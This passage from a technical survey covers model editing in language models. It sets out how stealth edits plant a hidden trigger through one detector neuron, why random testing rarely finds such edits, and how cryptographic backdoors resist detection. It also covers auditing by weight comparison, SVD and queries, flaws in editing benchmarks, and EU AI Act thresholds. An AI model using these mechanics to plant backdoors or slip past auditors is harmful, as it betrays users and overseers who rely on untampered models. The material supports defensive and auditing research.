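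Zhang and colleagues also trained random subsets of BERT's weights. On SST-2, consistency rose from 0.511 to 0.818 as the number of trainable weights fell from 110 million to one million, then dropped to 0.434 at 100,000, where training failed. They take the rise as support for their theory, but training fewer weights may also have reduced the total size of the edit, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

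The location of the changed weights was clearly important. In the 1,000-weight edits to BERT, more than half of the changed weights were in the trigger word's embedding. Because the word is rare, most reviews never use those weights. The first-order formula predicts that changing any number of them has no side effect on those reviews.

Fine-tuning allows a more direct test of whether the size of a weight change predicts harm. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, in many different ways, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The L1 size of the weight change explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits explained 96%.

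The fit with KL divergence was weaker for language models, at 71%, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. Both papers study training on a whole task, which may differ from a targeted edit.

Shenfeld and colleagues also examined a report that reinforcement learning produces sparse updates. In their experiments, the sparsity came from a number format that rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically, so an L0 count can depend on the number format of the weights.

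### One detector and one response

The most selective edits discussed here are not especially sparse. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how to change a model's response to one prompt by replacing all the incoming and outgoing weights of one neuron. In GPT-J, that is 8,192 weights and a bias.

The incoming weights turn the neuron into a detector. Before the MLP's first weight matrix, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state, so that after a fixed adjustment it lies on a sphere of radius 1. Let φ(p) be the resulting point for a prompt p, and τ the point for the trigger, the prompt whose response the edit should change. The detector calculates

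> f(p) = α × (φ(p)·τ − 1 + θ)

The inner product φ(p)·τ is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so it equals 1 when they coincide. The detector fires when the cosine exceeds 1 − θ. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005, so the angle must be less than about 5.7 degrees. On the trigger, f equals αθ. On most other prompts, f is strongly negative because α is large (10,000 in the experiments), and the activation function turns it into almost zero.

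Gradient descent sets the outgoing weights to a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the detector fires. On other prompts, the model multiplies this vector by almost zero. In the first-order formula, the gradient entries of all the new outgoing weights are close to zero on those prompts, so replacing the whole column barely changes the output. The edit is selective even though α makes the new incoming weights large.

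The only unavoidable side effect is losing the old neuron. Sutton and colleagues replace the neuron whose incoming weights have the smallest L1 norm, assuming that its removal will affect the model least. ROME's edit, by contrast, has no threshold, so it adds some multiple of the same vector to the layer's output for every key that is not perpendicular to v.

### How often the detector fires by mistake

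Whether other prompts set off the detector depends on how widely their points spread over the sphere. Sutton and colleagues measure this with the intrinsic dimension. If x and y are the points for two prompts drawn independently at random, the intrinsic dimension at a threshold t is

> n = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ t)

On the unit sphere, (x − y)·y equals x·y − 1, so P is the probability that two random prompts lie within a certain angle of each other. Each halving of that probability raises n by 1. The −1 in the definition of n sets the scale so that n equals d for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, with t = 0.

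The first theorem takes t = 2θ(θ − 2). For any fixed trigger, it states that

> P(a random prompt fires the detector) ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2)

The bound follows from comparing two independent prompts. If both fire the detector, each lies within 5.7 degrees of τ, so they lie within about 11.5 degrees of each other. By the definition of n, two random prompts are that close with probability 2^(−(1+n)). The probability that both fire the detector is the square of the probability that one does, so the probability for one prompt is at most 2^(−(1+n)/2). This bound is about 0.07% if n is 20 and about 2% if n is 10.

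In the second theorem, the test prompt is fixed and the trigger is random, for example a sentence with random typos added. The probability that the test prompt fires the detector has the same bound, but n now describes the spread of the possible triggers. The proof is the same with the roles swapped. Someone who chooses the triggers can pick a widely spread set, which makes the edit hard to find by testing.

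Both bounds are averages over a particular distribution of prompts. A rephrasing of the trigger may be much more likely to set off the detector than a typical prompt from that distribution.

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, a non-transformer language model. They made 1,000 separate edits from each of two datasets. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts from the same dataset triggered the detectors. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension and gave worse results, as the theorem predicts. They also ran 1,000 detectors on thousands of documents of other kinds and found no false alarms in Llama or GPT-J and a false alarm rate of about 0.016% in Mamba.

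A single edit raised Llama's perplexity on other prompts by 0.07% on average, compared with 3.6% for ROME. In later layers, most of this increase came from removing the old neuron. On one short science test, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.90% to 48.44% after an edit, and it fell by the same amount when Sutton and colleagues only set the old neuron to zero.

Another method adds a new block to the model, with one neuron per edit and a normalisation step designed to spread the points out. After 10,000 edits, at least 99.8% of them still worked, and at most 0.08% of the other prompts from the dataset triggered a detector. In GPT-J, the intrinsic dimension for this block was 16.7, which gives a bound of about 0.2%.

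A high intrinsic dimension lets a developer correct one answer, or an attacker plant one, with very few side effects. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the most editable models are also the most vulnerable.

This precision is a drawback for anyone who wants to update a fact, because the correction could fail when users phrase the question differently. Sutton and colleagues aimed to change the response to a single prompt and did not measure generalisation. But when they used a prompt with typos as the trigger, versions with other typos rarely activated the detector.

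### Rephrased questions and free-running answers

Methods that aim to update a fact everywhere also do worse in realistic use than their usual scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's answers to the questions it had got wrong. With one edit at a time on Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited models answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% in standard evaluations of the same methods.

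Most of the gap comes from two practices in the standard evaluation. The first is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, so an early mistake cannot affect later predictions. The second is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. On Llama-3-8B, 95.4% of ROME's edits passed when Yang and colleagues cut the output to that length, but only 47.8% did when the model wrote until it stopped on its own. One edited model gave the correct answer, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

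In some of these failures, therefore, the model produced the new fact but did not stop after it. Adding a task instruction to the prompt helped the model stop, but ROME's score still fell from 78.3% to 55.6% without the cut-off. For rephrased questions, the average score over all methods and three models was 77.9% under the standard evaluation and 35.1% under the realistic one.

An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes who leads a country, the model should also change its answer about where that country's leader was born. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and the ability to reason with an edited fact portability. Yang and colleagues left portability out, so their figures do not cover this kind of failure. A stealth edit would probably fail such a test, because its detector responds only to prompts whose hidden states almost match the trigger's.

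### Damage from successive edits

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. The average success rate fell to 9.3%, or under 3% without FT-M, a fine-tuning method that reached 40.5%. Locality averaged 21.3%. GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights, kept every unrelated answer but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

Damage appears sooner with some editing methods than with others. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME's scores for retaining edits and preserving other answers both fell to zero within 25 edits to GPT-2 XL. In the same test, MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. An earlier draft of the paper described compounding damage as a general property of weight editing, but the revised version limits that claim to ROME. But in Yang and colleagues' longer test, MEMIT's success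 rate was at most 0.2%.

Small edits can add up to a large change in the weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the L2 norm of one GPT-J matrix grew from 105.51 to 20,946.66 over 10,000 edits.

Developers of editing methods have mainly tried to control this growth. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that models edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods fell to near-zero scores on general language tasks, typically within 4,000 edits. Its own method avoided this collapse through all 20,877 edits in CounterFact, though scores on one task declined noticeably. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, kept general abilities close to their original level, and that two earlier methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, largely preserved them too.

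Liu and colleagues found that with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, the norms of the five edited matrices in Qwen3-8B were between 170 and 191 after 1,000 CounterFact edits and between 189 and 214 after 10,000. With the version that only adds past keys to C₀, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and accuracy on a sentiment test dropped at the same time.

The logarithmic bound for that version assumes that keys and residuals stay below fixed limits. Both can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse, as Liu and colleagues note, so the guarantee is weakest at that point.

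These replies show that collapse is avoidable, but they do not resolve the objection about realistic answers. Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer is the most probable output for the prompt, and *KLOD* still uses teacher forcing, so neither test shows what the model writes when it has to continue and stop on its own.

### What locality scores miss

The usual tests of locality also have problems. One test counts an unrelated answer as preserved if the edited model gives the dataset's answer. Another, used for counterfactual edits, checks only that the old answer is still more probable than the one the edit inserted. If an edit changes one person's workplace from Illinois to Massachusetts, the model's answer for a colleague passes this test as long as Illinois is more probable than Massachusetts, even if a third place is now more probable than both.

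Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, first applied the usual tests to an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 2,000 ZsRE questions, the model's answers agreed with the dataset 33% of the time, and even then the wording matched exactly in only 0.5% of cases. On the questions where it disagreed, the model still predicted 37.6% of the dataset's answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, partly because some words are easy to guess from the ones before them, whatever the question, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts".

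They then made 2,000 MCF edits at once with MEMIT at different preservation strengths λ.

| λ | Old answer beats new one | KL divergence | Most likely token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The standard score barely changed, but the edited model's top next token changed in about a quarter of cases. On ZsRE, the share of unchanged tokens fell from 82.6% at the highest λ to 29.4% at the lowest. The teacher-forcing score stayed above the unedited model's 38.5% throughout.

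Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the original, using KL divergence or the overlap between the two models' most likely next tokens. When they ranked ten editing methods on both datasets, the rankings from the standard locality scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.82 for the new measures. AlphaEdit and MEMIT had similar standard scores, but on ZsRE AlphaEdit left the most likely token unchanged in 32.6% of cases, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

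The choice of measure also affects how to read the results on successive edits. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, Qwen3-8B had a locality score of 38.2% with the batch-equivalent method. Without a score for the unedited Qwen model, it is hard to tell how much damage the edits did, because an unedited Llama model gets about the same score under teacher forcing. General benchmarks can make damage look smaller than it is. RLEdit largely preserved general abilities in *More Edits, More Stable*, but in Liu, Xu and colleagues' test it kept the most likely token in only 2.6% of MCF cases. However, they made all the edits at once, which may not suit a method built for successive edits.

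Some developers have begun to use the stricter measures. Chen and colleagues used them to evaluate STO, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports them alongside the standard scores. *KLOD* also compares answers with those of the unedited model.

The new measures are limited too, as Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because they cover only the first token after the question. An edited model could begin with "The" instead of "It" and still give the same answer, or keep its first word and give a different answer.

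## Whether an auditor can find a small edit

An auditor with a copy of the original weights can find any stored edit, however small, by comparing the two sets. Many auditors have only the suspect weights, or can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Some small edits are then practically impossible to find.

### Comparing with reference weights

Subtracting the reference weights from the suspect weights finds one altered weight among eight billion as reliably as it finds a full retraining.

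An auditor who only wants to know whether anything changed can compare hashes, without the full reference copy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and for the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a publisher posts the hash of its weights, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and check that the two match. The publisher can also prove that the hash came from them by signing it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

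A matching hash proves that the file is the one the publisher hashed, but not that nobody had already tampered with it. Sutton and colleagues list redistributors, disgruntled employees and malware as possible sources of a secret edit. Checking the hash exposes an edit by a redistributor, but not one that an employee makes before the company signs the weights, because the signature then covers the edited version.

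The hash also covers only the stored file. Attacks that flip bits in memory alter the loaded weights, so the file on disk still matches its hash. An operator can hash the loaded weights from time to time, but this misses any change that appears and disappears between checks. For small networks, bit-flip verification can show which weights most need protection.

Harmless changes alter the hash too. Converting the weights to another number format changes most of them slightly, so the auditor has to convert the reference weights the same way before comparing. Reordering or rescaling hidden units changes many weights without changing any output. The auditor then has to match up the units before subtracting, or the result will be a long list of differences even when only one matters.

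### Reading the list of changes

A sparse edit gives a short list of changed weights, but the list can be hard to understand. Two sign flips destroyed ResNet-50's accuracy, and an auditor who saw only those two changes would have to run the network to find out what they do.

A dense low-rank edit can be easier to interpret. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reports that the weight changes made by locate-then-edit methods leak the data that the developer edited. MEMIT's formula for a single fact suggests one way this can happen. The edit is Δ = r vᵀ, so any nonzero row gives the direction of v. Since v = (C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹k, it follows that

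> C₀v = (1 − kᵀv) × k

Multiplying v by C₀ therefore gives a multiple of the key k, which represents the subject of the edited fact. In the earlier example with two inputs and three outputs, v was (0.4, −0.2) and C₀ had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the product is (0.6, 0), a multiple of the true key, (1, 0). An auditor with δ and an estimate of C₀ could compare the product's direction with the keys for a list of names. An auditor may thus learn more from the 45 million weights that ROME changes in LLaMA-2-7B than from two flipped signs.

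The same leak is a problem for developers who edit a model to erase sensitive data it has memorised, since anyone with the weights from before and after the edit may be able to reconstruct that data. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* proposes a defence against this and suggests that policymakers consider "edit auditability" as a standard compliance requirement. These goals may conflict, because a defence that hides the edited data from attackers could also hide it from auditors.

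### Clearing an input with a margin bound

Evans and Tanner's margin bound lets an auditor who knows the edit δ rule out that it changed a particular answer if the original margin is larger than L times the L1 cost of δ. Here L limits how fast the logits for that input can change as the weights change.

Suppose someone adds 0.5 to the weight from hidden unit 2 to label 1 in the eight-weight classifier. For an edit to the output layer, L is the largest hidden value.

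| Input | Hidden values | Original margin of label 2 | L × L1 cost | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0, 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −0.5) | 2, 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The bound clears (3, 4) and (1, 0). It does not clear (1, −0.5), where the edit does flip the answer.

For a single input, an auditor with both copies can run them and compare the outputs. The bound is more useful when the auditor needs to cover every edit up to a given size, such as possible memory faults, or a range of inputs on which L is known to hold.

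This check cannot clear all inputs. The classifier's logits vary continuously, so the margin reaches zero somewhere on any continuous path from an input with label 1 to an input with label 2. Near that point, the margin is smaller than L times the L1 cost of almost any edit. Text prompts are discrete, so a language model's margin may never be exactly zero, but there are far too many prompts to check them all.

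### Finding an edit in the suspect weights alone

Earlier methods for detecting knowledge edits start from a list of facts that someone may have changed. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to work without such a list and without the original weights or the editing prompt. They concentrated on ROME and a close variant, r-ROME.

Youssef and colleagues' tracing method, EditScope, trains a model to output the answer that an edit inserted. It puts an edited matrix into the model, feeds the model five meaningless tokens, and adjusts other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the inserted answer. They trained it on 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, which are kinds of fact such as a person's occupation. They tested it on new edits, including some from 11 relations not in the training set.

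To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength, or singular value. A ROME edit is itself a strong rank-one piece, so it tends to appear near the top. They removed the k strongest pieces and checked whether the model's next token then matched the original model's. The table gives results for ROME, using the best k up to 15 for each model.

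| Model | Inserted answer identified | Identified, new relations | Original next token restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing only the strongest piece restored 87.1% of the original next tokens in GPT2-XL but 5.5% in Llama-3-8B, where the edit was spread over several pieces. Removing 15 pieces from Llama-3-8B did not lower its scores on six general language tasks. However, an auditor without the original model would not know the best number of pieces (k) to remove.

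The results depend heavily on the editing method. EditScope identified 91.2% of MEMIT's inserted answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 66.2% in Mistral-7B, but less than 3% of AlphaEdit's in either model tested. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high scores to overfitting, because ROME makes the inserted answer far too probable and AlphaEdit avoids this. Trying to reverse AlphaEdit's changes to Llama-3-8B meant removing 2,162 pieces, which restored only 64% of the original next tokens.

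EditScope also presents a practical difficulty, because Youssef and colleagues made its training examples by editing a clean model hundreds of times. An auditor with that clean model could find an edit just by subtracting the clean weights from the suspect ones. Without the clean model, the auditor would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect weights, which is a different test from the one they ran.

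An auditor may need less preparation to detect only that someone has edited a matrix. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update point the same way, which makes the rows of the edited matrix unusually similar to one another. In Llama-3-8B, about half of the rows point each way, so this effect doesn't appear. Youssef and colleagues also removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary text. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama-3-8B, at 1.84 against 1.36.

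Removing the strongest pieces also removes legitimate edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only chosen edits. They shrink each entry in the strongest pieces by its own learned factor between 0 and 1. Training pushes the model's answers on the chosen facts towards those it gives with all the strongest pieces removed, and penalises changes to the hidden states of tokens outside the subject.

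Jiang and colleagues made 100 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and used their method to reverse 50 of them. For edits made with ROME, 76% of the reversed facts then matched the original model's next token, and 84% of the other edited facts kept their edited one. Removing all the strongest pieces kept only 31% of those other edits. For edits made with MEMIT, selective reversal restored 59% of the chosen facts and kept 55% of the other edits. Using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back worked equally well on those facts and preserved more of the other edits (91% for ROME and 77% for MEMIT), though on ZsRE the new method generally preserved more. Jiang and colleagues assume that an auditor has already identified the facts to reverse, so their method does not find edits.

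### Would this work for sparse edits?

None of these experiments gives a detection rate for edits to a few individual weights, but the rate is probably low. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random weights with a typical size of 0.02, the largest singular value is about 2.6. A rank-one edit that changes every weight by 0.001, a twentieth of the typical size, has a singular value of about 4.1, so it stands out. Changing one weight by 0.5, which is 25 times the typical size, gives a singular value of only 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from the others.

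The same principle applies to trained matrices, although they are not random. The singular values measure the L2 norm of a rank-one edit, and a sparse edit can have a small L2 norm. An auditor could instead look for unusually large individual weights. That might expose a change of 0.5 but not one of 0.03, and trained networks already contain some very large weights.

Rescaling a row of weights and rounding it again leaves a different kind of trace. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) points out that this has the same effect as compressing a JPEG image twice. For example, multiplying the whole numbers from 1 to 8 by 1.4 and rounding gives 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11, so 2, 5 and 9 never occur. Such gaps in a row's values suggest that someone has rescaled it. The pattern appears only across many weights, so changing a single weight would not produce it.

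### How many queries it takes

Someone who can only query the model has to come across an input on which the edit changes the output. If random test inputs trigger the edit with probability q, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance of finding it is therefore

> 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

For a 95% chance, N must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q), which is about 3 ÷ q when q is small.

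| Probability that a test triggers the edit | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The first row describes the least damaging fault sneaking edit to the MNIST classifier, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. At least 0.8% of the classifier's answers must have changed from right to wrong, so an auditor who knows the original network's answers could probably detect the edit with a few hundred images. At 1,000 queries a second, three million tests take 50 minutes and three billion take about five weeks.

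By the same formula, an auditor who finds nothing in 10,000 random tests can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.03%.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the auditor will recognise the altered output as wrong and that the tests come from a distribution that includes the trigger. A plausible false statement is harder to recognise than a mislabelled digit. If the trigger is one particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random ten-token sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of matching it. This is why Sutton and colleagues consider stealth edits so hard to find by conventional testing.

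Queries are much more informative when the auditor already suspects that a particular fact was edited. A model's vocabulary usually allows the same text to be split into tokens in several ways. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that an edit made with the standard split can fail when the question is split differently, and the model then gives its old answer. The paper's method searches through alternative splits to detect whether a fact has changed and to recover the earlier answer. It doesn't need the original model, but the auditor still has to know which question to ask.

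### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor's trigger can be so rare that no feasible number of tests would find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions, for two kinds of access to the model.

The proof for an auditor who can only query the model uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it answers as before. Assuming that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, no efficient test can find an input on which the altered and original models differ. If a forgery attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the formula above gives about 10³⁹ tests for a 95% chance of finding such an input. This method works for any model, but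 the signature check needs many additional weights. An auditor with access to the weights might notice the check, and subtracting reference weights would reveal it.

The other result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. It covers networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output layer. A malicious trainer draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Moving an input along that direction changes the output. For one family of these networks, Goldwasser and colleagues show that distinguishing the altered weights from ordinary ones would require solving continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because an efficient solution would also solve difficult lattice problems.

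They conclude that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This rules out a detection method that works on every classifier, but many particular backdoors remain detectable. Neither construction is a small edit to an existing network. In the random-feature case, the trainer chooses the whole hidden layer, so an auditor may have no clean copy to compare it with. If the trainer had to take the random numbers from a public source, the auditor could make a clean copy by repeating the training exactly.

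*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can only mislabel training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The proof treats the attacker's training procedure as a learning algorithm. If the procedure can install a trigger rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run it to recover the rule. These attackers therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

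Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. Both rates stayed at chance when recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof does not cover direct weight edits. Kaneko notes that Goldwasser and colleagues used the randomness of training, and that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a backdoor directly into the weights. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are hard to get when the trigger is rare.

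Sometimes an operator can neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f. Then

> f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the model about x, the operator chooses a random r from a very wide range, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Each question looks almost random on its own, even if an attacker chose x to contain the trigger. If random inputs set off the backdoor with probability q, the result is wrong with a probability of about 2q at most, provided the model is otherwise accurate. The rarity that hides the backdoor from testing therefore makes this defence reliable. Cryptographers call the technique random self-reduction. It depends on a simple relationship between answers to different questions, which ordinary language does not have.

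### Legal thresholds for modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider only if the changes significantly alter how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses.

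Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

A small edit falls far below these thresholds. Suppose an editor runs 25 forward and backward passes, each on 1,000 tokens, through a model with eight billion weights. At about six operations per weight per token, this takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 28 million times less than the lower fallback threshold. Changing a chosen output weight takes a single addition. Sutton and colleagues report that a stealth attack often needs so little computation that it can run on a laptop.

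The Commission reasons that a modification using so much compute can be expected to change a model significantly. The sign-flip experiments show that a modification using less compute can also do so. Because the compute figure is only indicative, a regulator could argue that an edit with drastic effects meets the underlying test of significant change even if it used little compute. Somebody would have to discover the edit first, and the argument would be harder to make for a stealth edit, which barely affects general performance. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says that its approach may change.

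The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has had the power to enforce the providers' duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) links the amendment to delays in preparing standards and new deadlines for high-risk systems.

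The guidelines treat edits by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, whatever their size, and the provider generally has to keep the model's technical documentation up to date. Providers of models with systemic risk must also keep assessing those risks and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This security duty is more relevant to secret edits than the compute threshold is, because it applies however much computing power an intruder uses.
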